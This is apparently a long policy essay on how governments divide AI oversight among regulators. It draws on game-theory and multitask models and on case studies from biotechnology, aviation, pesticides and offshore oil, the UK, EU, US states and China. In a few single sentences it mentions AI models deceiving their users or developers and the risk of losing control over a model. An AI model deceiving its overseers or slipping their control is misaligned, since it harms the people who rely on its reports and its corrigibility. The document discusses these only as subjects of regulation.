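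The argument for relying on existing regulators is much weaker for harms that begin with the model itself. If a developer trains a model that deceives its users, the FDA might notice a misleading diagnosis and the SEC a misleading stock tip, but neither would examine the training. Knowing about medicine or banking also doesn't make a regulator good at testing software. Governments can partly address this with a central technical body that helps the other regulators, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute. They still have to decide which regulator acts when a harm falls partly within several remits.

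### The regulatory commons

The law professor William Buzbee described this problem in 2003 as a "regulatory commons". Regulators share an opportunity to act but leave it unused, whereas herders in the tragedy of the commons overgraze the pasture they share.

When many agencies could deal with a harm, doing nothing is the safer choice for each of them. The public is unlikely to blame any one agency for ignoring the harm, and an agency that does act can expect little credit because it cannot control the others, whose decisions may undo its work.

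The volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out in 1985, is a simple game-theory model of this kind of waiting. Suppose any one of several agencies could stop the AI agents that keep knocking online shops offline. Ending the outages is worth 1 to every agency, whoever does the work, but an agency that acts gives up 0.5, so it is left with 0.5 for certain. An agency that waits gets 1 if another acts and nothing if none does. Acting and waiting are equally attractive only when the chance that all the others wait is 0.5.

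If each of n agencies waits with the same probability, that probability raised to the power n−1 must equal 0.5. The chance that all n wait is then 0.5 raised to the power n/(n−1). More generally, the cost of acting divided by the value of the outcome replaces 0.5.

| Agencies that could act | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts if the cost is only a tenth of the value | Chance that nobody acts if each agency independently acts half the time |
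|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 3% | 13% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |

In the model, an agency on its own always acts because the outcome is worth more than the effort. When more agencies are added, each becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of none acting rises. But the effort required matters more than the number of agencies. If acting takes little effort, it is rare for all of them to wait, even when there are ten.

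The model leaves out communication between agencies. The game also has other stable outcomes, in which one agency always acts and the rest rely on it, and a president or a statute can produce one by naming a lead agency. The model ignores differences between agencies, though one with a large staff or an angry constituency has more reason to act. It gives the volunteer no extra reward, but the SEC and the CFTC spent years in court over products that each wanted to regulate. It leaves out harms that need several agencies to act at once. It fits best where the work is burdensome and thankless and nobody is in charge.

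### Overlap as backup

The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. If agencies fail independently, each extra agency makes it less likely that all of them will miss a problem. Engineers use spare parts for the same reason. The political scientist Martin Landau applied this reasoning to government in 1969, citing an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because other parts of the aircraft could compensate. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes Landau's point that adding spare parts one at a time reduces the risk of total failure exponentially.

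On this view, reformers who merge offices to save money remove backup capacity. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) gives the example of Chrysler, which ran an assembly line without a stock of parts. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

Overlapping jurisdiction worked in the Cruise case, where California's DMV learned from another agency what the company had left out. European regulators provided no such check on AIG, because they left supervision of the group to the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

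The two theories disagree about whether agencies respond to each other's presence. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) accepts that duplication reduces failure if agencies' errors are unrelated, but objects that officials, unlike engine parts, adjust their effort when they know someone else is on the job. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which overlap helps when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's, because the agencies check one another. When they already share the legislature's aims, they tend to rely on each other's work and the result is worse. Overlap also makes it more expensive for an industry to win over its regulators, since it has to lobby several.

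Gersen adds that uncertainty over whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to uncertainty over whether either does. Congress may even leave a boundary vague on purpose so that agencies develop expertise to claim jurisdiction. This could work for AI where agencies want the jurisdiction.

Overlap is normal in American government. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research that *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives several reasons. Lawmakers may want the expertise of more than one agency, or may split a power because they cannot agree on who should have it. Often the overlap is unplanned, because successive Congresses added new powers to old ones. Overlap then tends to last because committees, agencies and the groups they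 serve all defend their share.

Dividing responsibility among agencies is also expensive. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety, and in 2008 the GAO found their oversight inconsistent and poorly coordinated. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how this fragmentation affects companies. Firms overseen by several agencies have higher costs and grow more slowly, and small ones are more likely to close. Inconsistency between agencies harms firms more than duplication does.

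Freeman and Rossi would keep the agencies and make them work together, through required consultation, written agreements and joint rules. One of their cases is cars. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate greenhouse gases, a power the agency had denied having. NHTSA already set fuel-economy standards, which have nearly the same effect as limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and the two agencies later wrote a joint rule. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, distinguish overlap from coordination more sharply. Agencies can have either one without the other, and more overlap might have stopped banks from choosing the weakest supervisor.

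### Biotechnology under old statutes

The United States has spread oversight of a general-purpose technology across existing regulators before. By the early 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to use the technique in drugs, crops, pesticides and industrial microbes. In 1984 a White House working group began studying how to regulate these products. The resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), published by the Office of Science and Technology Policy, concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. The FDA would review engineered drugs and most foods, the EPA would take microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would take plants.

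The officials' reasons would be familiar in debates about AI. They argued that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones and gave companies more certainty, and that a single statute was impractical because the products fell into so many fields. They also anticipated the commons problem, so they tried to give each use of a product to one agency and named a lead where several had a role. The agencies promised reviews of comparable rigour and agreed to let one another's scientists take part.

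Some experts doubted that the statutes were broad enough. According to a law review article by Fogelman, an earlier committee of 18 agencies had concluded that the statutes did not adequately cover biotechnology research. The Federal Plant Pest Act, for example, applied only if an engineered organism harmed plants. In 1989 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an official body that advises on how agencies work, urged the president and Congress to examine whether regulation under existing statutes was inadequate or excessive.

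The pest law became the weak point. In 1987 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the Agriculture Department responsible for crops, wrote rules for organisms that were, or might be, plant pests. The rules covered most engineered crops because of how scientists then made them, which had little to do with any danger from the finished plant. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* explains that breeders mostly used a bacterium called *Agrobacterium* to carry new genes into the plant, along with DNA from bacteria or viruses, and the rules classed these sources as plant pests.

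In September 2010 Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, wrote to APHIS about a Kentucky bluegrass it had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The tolerance gene came from thale cress, a small weed, and Scotts had added genetic material from rice and corn. It had not used a plant pest as a source of DNA or to insert the DNA. APHIS agreed in *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) that its biotechnology rules did not apply. Scotts could sell the grass without federal approval and test it outdoors without a permit, although a different engineered grass had earlier escaped from the company's test plots, according to Pollack's *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation* (2011).

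APHIS also considered the grass under its authority over noxious weeds, which two campaign groups had petitioned it in 2002 to use on engineered bluegrass. After a risk assessment, the agency decided that the likely harm did not justify a listing, as APHIS's *Noxious Weeds Program Proposed Rules* records. Farm and Dairy's *USDA responds to regulation requests regarding Kentucky bluegrass* reports that the department encouraged Scotts to develop its own stewardship measures. The grass therefore avoided the review that requires a company to get permission before planting, and was assessed under weed rules that require officials to justify a restriction.

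Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass* that a plant with no potential to be a pest "can escape regulation entirely". Within months, a Scotts vice president cited the bluegrass decision as a precedent in *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass* (Shank, 2012), a letter to the department about the company's plans to test another engineered lawn grass.

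The department had anticipated the gap. It began considering in 2004 whether to add its weed authority to the biotechnology rules, and formally proposed this in 2008, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). The rule it issued in 2020 left the weed authority out and exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Federal judge James Donato struck the rule down on 2 December 2024. Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* quotes his criticism that the agency had dropped its position without mentioning the concerns behind it.

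The ruling brought back the older rules and their plant-pest trigger. APHIS announced in *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* that it had restarted the process for developers to ask whether a plant is regulated. At least 99 plants exempted under the 2020 rule kept their exemptions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

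APHIS had authority over weeds and said for more than a decade that it wanted to use it, so the statute was not the main obstacle. The gap led to no known disaster. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that engineered foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. That counts in favour of the framework, though it is hard to say how much of this safety record is due to regulation and how much to the plants themselves.

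### The United Kingdom's plan

The British government chose a similar approach for AI in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked regulators to apply them within their existing remits. The principles had no legal force, but ministers said they expected to later introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to them. They also said a central team would look for risks in the gaps between regulators. In February 2024 they offered £10 million to improve regulators' skills, a small sum across so many bodies, and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI.

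The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, published an assessment in July 2023 that included legal analysis from the firm AWO. The institute concluded that large parts of the economy had no regulator, or only a patchy set of regulators, to apply the principles. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment. Schools and the police answer to an uneven mix of bodies, and no regulator directly supervises much of what central government does, such as administering benefits.

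Software that allocates workers' shifts shows how the gap arises. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could act if the software discriminated, the Information Commissioner's Office if it misused personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive if it endangered workers. No regulator is responsible for checking whether it treats workers reasonably. Each has other priorities, and an employee may never learn enough about a decision to complain to any of them. These conditions resemble Buzbee's commons.

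Four British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. In 2024 they piloted a service that gave companies joint answers to questions about AI that crossed their remits. This reduces the burden of inconsistent regulation on firms, but it helps less with harms in fields where none of the four has a role.

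The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but the UK still relies mainly on existing regulators.

### The Online Safety Act and chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, makes online services assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from some legal content. Most of its duties apply to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what others have posted. The Act also has age-check rules for providers that publish pornography.

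Whether a chatbot falls into these categories depends on how it works. Ofcom explained its view in November 2024, after users of Character.AI had made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. If users can create and share chatbots, the service is user-to-user. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. But a chatbot that talks privately with one person, without searching the web or letting people share the results, is probably outside the main duties. Campaigners argued that this left out many of the companion products that worried them most, and by late 2025 ministers had accepted that there might be a gap.

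The distinction soon mattered in practice. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok was available both within the social network X, where the images spread, and as a separate app and website. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it said that it could not investigate the separate service for creating illegal images, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. The same model could make the same picture in both places, but only X clearly let users see one another's posts. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation under data-protection law.

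The prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised that month to bring every AI chatbot under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The government used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament and has since passed, to let ministers amend the Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Regulations are faster to make than another Act and can keep pace with the technology, but they get much less scrutiny. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, had pressed for duties on chatbots in the statute itself.

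The power also covers only illegal content. A companion chatbot that encourages a user to kill herself could fall within it, because encouraging suicide is a crime. But a chatbot that responds warmly to a user who says she has stopped eating, and never mentions a doctor, has probably produced nothing illegal.

### Lists, thresholds and exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in nearly every field, so it avoids many of the gaps left by older definitions. But its legislators still had to decide which systems deserved strict rules, and they used lists and thresholds to do so.

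Some practices are banned, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Systems classed as "high-risk" must meet requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, or if its use appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. A system with a listed use is exempt if it only performs a narrow task that doesn't materially influence a decision and it doesn't profile people. The provider makes the initial judgement on whether this exemption applies and must document it.

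The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add new uses to the list, but only within the eight areas. Covering a serious risk outside those areas would require new legislation. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties because the EU left them to their own safety laws.

For general-purpose models, the Act sets the boundary by computing power. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce severe dangers. Regulators can measure computing power before a model is in wide use, which is hard to do with harm. But computing power is an imperfect guide to capability, and a developer might get similar abilities with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it on other grounds, so the boundary is more flexible than a definition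 such as "plant pest".

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and partly because governments wanted it. A surveillance system that an intelligence agency uses falls outside the Act, but the Act applies if the police start using the same system to investigate ordinary crime. EU bodies cannot easily check where one use ends and the other begins, because the agencies rarely disclose either.

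The AI Office, which sits in the Commission's digital department, shares enforcement with authorities that each country chooses. Spain set up a new agency, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies. Ireland's approach is close to Britain's, but with binding duties. Financial supervisors generally cover AI that banks use in their regulated business, and the Act points governments towards data-protection authorities for much police use of AI.

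In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties after industry lobbied for relief and the technical standards companies needed were late. The same amending law added a ban prompted largely by Grok.

| Date | What starts to apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Original list of banned practices | National authorities |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | AI Office, which could fine them from August 2026 |
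| August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | National authorities |
| December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse | National authorities |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | National authorities |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | National product regulators |

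A company that sells a companion chatbot in Europe must tell users that the chatbot is a machine and may not manipulate them in ways likely to cause significant harm. Companionship is not on the high-risk list, so the company doesn't have to test how the chatbot responds to a user in crisis. If the developer of the underlying model also makes the chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. If a separate firm makes the chatbot, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot.

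## Competing duties: why agencies neglect risks they are allowed to regulate

Ireland gave duties under the EU AI Act to 15 existing bodies that already had other work. Regulators like these can have all the authority they need over AI and still leave it until last. American courts seldom intervene when this happens. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs that it had approved only for other uses. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot review a decision not to enforce a law unless the statute limits the agency's choice.

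The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies choose among competing duties according to their sense of mission, the staff's shared belief about the agency's main job. This belief comes from their training, their colleagues and the work itself more than from the statute. Ambitious employees avoid tasks outside the mission because such work does little for their careers, so those tasks get less money and less able people. As FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover kept the bureau out of drug enforcement partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. Wilson also saw advantages in a strong mission, since people who believe in their work need less supervision.

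The law professor Eric Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easy to measure. His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife. It is much easier to measure the timber that leaves a forest than to count a rare and secretive bird. This neglect can happen even if industry hasn't won the agency over and the staff sincerely want what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure what the staff want and so judges the agency by what it can see.

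### The multitask model

Biber's argument builds on an economic model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) of workers whose jobs have several parts. For example, a school might pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model both can be right, because a reward for one task also draws attention away from the others.

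As a simplified numerical example, suppose an agency issues drilling permits and inspects rigs. Let p be its effort on permits and i its effort on inspections, and let the burden of that effort be p²/2 + i²/2 + 0.5·p·i. The last term makes each task harder when the agency does more of the other, perhaps because the same engineers do both. The agency also gets a reward for each unit of effort, which stands for larger budgets, praise from Congress or fewer hostile hearings.

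The agency increases its effort on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For permits, this means that p + 0.5i equals the reward for permits. For inspections, i + 0.5p equals the reward for inspections. Solving the two equations together gives:

i = 4/3 × (reward for inspections − half the reward for permits)

| Arrangement | Reward for permits | Reward for inspections | Effort on permits | Effort on inspections |
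|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| One agency | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| One agency | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One agency | 3 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Two separate agencies | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When the reward for permits rises from 2 to 4, inspections stop, even though the reward for inspecting has not changed and nobody has told the agency to care less about safety. The agency's total effort rises from 2.67 to 4, so it looks busier from outside. Inspections stop once the reward for permits is twice the reward for inspecting.

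If the reward for permits is 3, Congress can restore inspections to their original level by raising the reward for inspections to 2.5, but only if it can measure them. If it counts inspections, the agency may do more of them and rush each one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes measurement errors and workers who dislike risk. In that model, when an important part of a job is hard to measure, the employer should instead weaken the rewards for the other parts, and sometimes pay a fixed wage. They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another.

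In the last row of the table, an agency that only inspects keeps its effort at 2 whatever happens to permits. This assumes that inspecting and permitting compete only for staff and attention. If they also conflict because careful inspections delay drilling, splitting them between two agencies will give the agencies the same conflict with each other.

Some duties make each other easier, which would make the last term in the cost formula negative. If that term were −0.5·p·i, raising the reward for permits from 2 to 3 would increase effort on inspections from 4 to 4.67. An agency with two duties therefore won't necessarily neglect one of them.

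The model describes a government agency only roughly. As Biber notes, Congress and the president can reward or punish an agency through its budget, hearings and appointments, but these are blunt tools that take up politicians' time. An agency could also solve the problem itself by finding better ways to measure the goals it neglects, but Biber thinks habit and the staff's professional background often prevent this. Foresters trained to grow timber, for example, have little reason to invent a better way of counting birds.

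Politicians can also give another agency a say. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects don't drive a species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce this. Biber expects such stronger checks to work better than comments from one agency to another, but they also lead to more delay and litigation.

### Aviation after 1996

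The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make flying safe and to promote it. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* that Transportation Secretary Federico Peña then asked Congress to re-examine the agency's two duties.

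That October, Congress changed the law. In a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* (1996) entitled "Elimination of dual mandate", it made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and deleted some of the wording about promotion. The House also wanted to remove the FAA's duty to encourage the development of civil aviation, but the Senate wanted to keep it and add safety to it, and the Senate won. The negotiators said in a joint statement that they wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

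Fatal airline crashes in the United States were much rarer in the following decade, but the new wording is a poor explanation because much else changed at the same time. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, in the summer after the crash the agency shut ValuJet down for more than two months and announced that it would hire 130 more inspectors and lawyers to deal with hazardous cargo. After another airliner exploded off New York in July, killing 230 people, President Bill Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety under Vice President Al Gore, and Congress provided $144 million for explosive-detection machines. In 1998 the FAA required smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like ValuJet's, a measure the NTSB had sought for ten years.

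Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and blames regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

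The MAX crashes suggest that putting safety first in a statute doesn't make an agency do so. They don't show that the old duty to promote flying was harmless, since part of it was still in the law. But Congress had also pressed the FAA for years to certify planes faster and let manufacturers do more of the checking, which explains the weak oversight of Boeing more simply than the 1958 duty does. Promotion and safety also partly support each other in aviation, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. ValuJet, for example, dropped its name when it merged with a smaller airline in 1997, a year after one of its planes crashed.

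### The Coast Guard after 2003

The US Coast Guard inspects ships, rescues people at sea, enforces fishing limits and responds to oil spills. In March 2003 it moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A bipartisan group of legislators had tried to keep it out of the new department to protect its environmental and safety work. Cuellar writes in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that budget shifts, new missions and the reorganisation then constrained the service's regulatory work.

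Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, suggest that this was partly deliberate. President George W. Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had. They argue that Bush wanted to avoid losing a fight with Congress, but also saw a chance to advance domestic policies unrelated to security. Agencies given new security duties without matching budgets would have to take money from their older work, including regulation that the administration didn't favour. On this account, the move weakened older mandates without repealing them. Cohen and colleagues see similar attempts at presidential control in earlier reorganisations, such as President Jimmy Carter's creation of the Department of Energy.

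In the 2002 law, Congress required the department to keep the Coast Guard's other missions intact. The GAO still reported in 2004 that the hours the service's ships and aircraft spent on port security had risen more than tenfold since before the attacks, while the hours spent on drug interdiction and fisheries had fallen. But much of the shift began in September 2001, when the Coast Guard was still part of the Department of Transportation, and the attacks would have pushed any host department toward port security.

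The GAO also found that results in most of the older missions had held steady. The Coast Guard could still save lives after its move to a security department, and it rescued more than 33,000 people when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Ship inspections are less visible than rescues and harder to count. In 2007, a review that the Coast Guard had commissioned from James Card, a retired vice admiral, reported complaints from the shipping industry that the service had let its expertise in marine safety decline. This pattern fits Biber's theory better than the idea that a host department crowds out everything unrelated to its own name. Industry complaints are weak evidence, though, and the Coast Guard had long moved its officers between jobs every few years, which also makes it hard to keep specialists.

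### Pesticides after 1970

Until 1970 the Department of Agriculture regulated pesticides under a 1947 law. Its main job was to help farmers produce more food, and pesticides helped them do it. In 1968 the GAO found that the department had not referred any violators for prosecution in 13 years, although some companies had broken the law repeatedly. The next year a House committee criticised the department for approving products over the objections of federal health officials.

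In December 1970 President Richard Nixon moved pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture to the newly created EPA. The statute stayed the same, and much of the staff transferred too. In June 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled almost all remaining uses of the insecticide DDT, four months before Congress strengthened the pesticide law. The agency later acted against other long-lasting insecticides, including aldrin and dieldrin.

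The DDT case comes close to a direct comparison of two host agencies, because the Department of Agriculture took part in the EPA's hearings and argued for keeping some uses of DDT. The two agencies considered much the same evidence under the same law and reached different conclusions. Within the EPA, the official who ran the hearings also recommended keeping the essential uses, but Ruckelshaus overruled him.

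Public opinion had also changed since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made pesticides a national issue in 1962, and millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day in April 1970. Environmental groups were already winning in court, and in January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to begin proceedings to cancel DDT's registrations. The Department of Agriculture had started to cancel some uses in 1969. By then, American use of DDT had fallen by more than four-fifths since 1959, partly because insects had become resistant to it, so a ban would cost farmers much less. Under the same pressure, the Department of Agriculture might have ended most uses of DDT a few years later. Of the four cases, this one is still the best evidence that a host department matters, because the statute and many of the staff stayed the same and the new agency went further than the old one wanted to.

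### Offshore oil after 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and regulated safety on the rigs. Its revenue, roughly $13 billion a year, was easy to measure, but safety was much harder to judge because major accidents were rare.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The next month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that his department would split the Minerals Management Service, which collected drilling revenue, leased offshore tracts and regulated safety, into three. A new office began collecting revenue in October 2010, and a year later leasing and safety went to separate bureaus. The presidential commission on the spill supported the separation.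 It found that revenue had dominated the agency's priorities and that its budget had not kept pace with drilling in deeper water.

The timing suggests that public attention did more than the new structure to bring about the safety requirement. Since 1991 the agency had been considering whether to require oil companies to run a formal system for managing safety risks, and the industry had preferred to keep such systems voluntary. The agency finalized the requirement in October 2010, six months after the explosion, while it still handled both leasing and safety. By then it had a temporary name, a new director and more money on the way.

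The public policy professor Christopher Carrigan argues in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that the Minerals Management Service's mixture of duties is a weak explanation for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The staff who collected royalties already worked separately from those who regulated rigs, so a conflict between the two duties could not easily have affected a safety inspector. Presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, and the agency acted accordingly. According to a Cato Institute review, the book also studies the US Federal Reserve and a Japanese agency that had to both promote and oversee nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

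Later events support Carrigan's emphasis on politics. The new safety bureau issued strict well-control rules in 2016, under President Barack Obama, and loosened them in 2019, under President Donald Trump, though its duties had not changed. The separation may still have helped, since a bureau without revenue targets has one less reason to hurry.

### Where governments have put AI oversight

An office tends to take on the priorities of the larger body it sits inside (the "host effect"). The host has a say over the office's money and leadership, and often supplies its staff, who bring their habits with them. Governments have chosen very different hosts for AI. The US government's testing centre sits in the Department of Commerce, whose main work is trade and business. California chose an emergency office, New York a financial regulator, and China an internet content regulator.

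California and New York passed similar laws on frontier models in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the two laws. Both require large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

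Both laws are milder than some earlier proposals. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Drafts of both current laws required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement before the final versions. Unlike the EU's code of practice for these models, neither law covers wider social harms such as large-scale manipulation, so neither applies when a companion chatbot fails a single suicidal user.

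| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration |
| Host's older work | Wildfires, earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks | Banks and insurers | Online content and data |
| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Public AI services that could influence opinion |
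| What the host receives | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Filings and security assessments |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |

California's law treats AI mainly as a possible source of emergencies. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from companies and the public, and developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general takes companies to court. An emergency office is used to events that begin clearly and need a quick response, so it may pay less attention to problems that build up slowly. The law partly addresses this by also requiring companies to report a model that deceives its developers in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. The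 office must publish annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can see little of its priorities beyond setting up the reporting system.

New York's original plan was closer to California's arrangement. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's division of homeland security and emergency services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after she and legislators agreed on changes, including the creation of an office within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules for developers, which fits the department's existing work of licensing companies and examining them regularly.

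The new office has no enforcement record yet, but its host, the Department of Financial Services, has dealt with AI before. In 2024 the department told insurers to check that AI did not discriminate unfairly against customers, and it warned banks and insurers about criminals using AI for fraud and cyberattacks. Since 2017 it has required the companies it supervises to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The deadline for AI incidents is also 72 hours, but that was in the bill before the department became the host. The department's examiners know a lot about security controls and the management of outside suppliers. They know much less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the office will depend heavily on whom it hires.

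Both states may lose this role soon after taking it on. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state AI rules, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to CSIS.

China's Cyberspace Administration has a much longer record. It controls what appears on the Chinese internet, and its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that threatens state power. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that developers should test for, starting with violations of those values, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.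 Since September 2025 the administration has also required labels on AI-generated content.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates political content, as one would expect, but it also addresses other AI risks. In December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers would have to look for signs that users were becoming emotionally dependent, and a human would have to take over if a user threatened suicide. An American company selling the same product can avoid the FDA by making no medical claims, but the Chinese regulator has authority over online services regardless of what their makers claim. The administration has also guided the drafting of a national AI safety framework that discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. That framework is voluntary, whereas the content rules are binding.

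China's leaders probably gave AI to this body because they already cared most about political content, so its emphasis may reflect their priorities more than its own habits. The same problem affects every comparison between host agencies, because a government that fears disasters will choose an emergency office and one that wants exports will choose a trade department.

California and New York offer a better test because their laws cover nearly the same companies and risks. The same few developers will report to both, sometimes about the same incident. If New York's office concentrates on security controls and suppliers while California's concentrates on plans for responding to disasters, the agency hosting each office will be a more likely explanation than the definitions in the statutes. The offices' different powers will be another possible explanation, since New York's can make rules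 while California's mainly receives reports.

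## AI safety institutes: what their names and remits cover

Unlike the AI offices in California and New York, which legislators created by law, most of the bodies that test advanced AI for governments have no statutory basis. Britain and the United States announced the first two of these bodies, called AI safety institutes, in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed. The institutes study advanced models and advise ministers, but they usually cannot order companies to do anything. They test a private model before release only if its developer agrees to provide it.

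An institute like this has no triggering definition limiting its work, so its staff can study any risk ministers choose. But ministers can narrow that work quickly, as the American government did in 2025 when it issued its institute's new remit in a press release.

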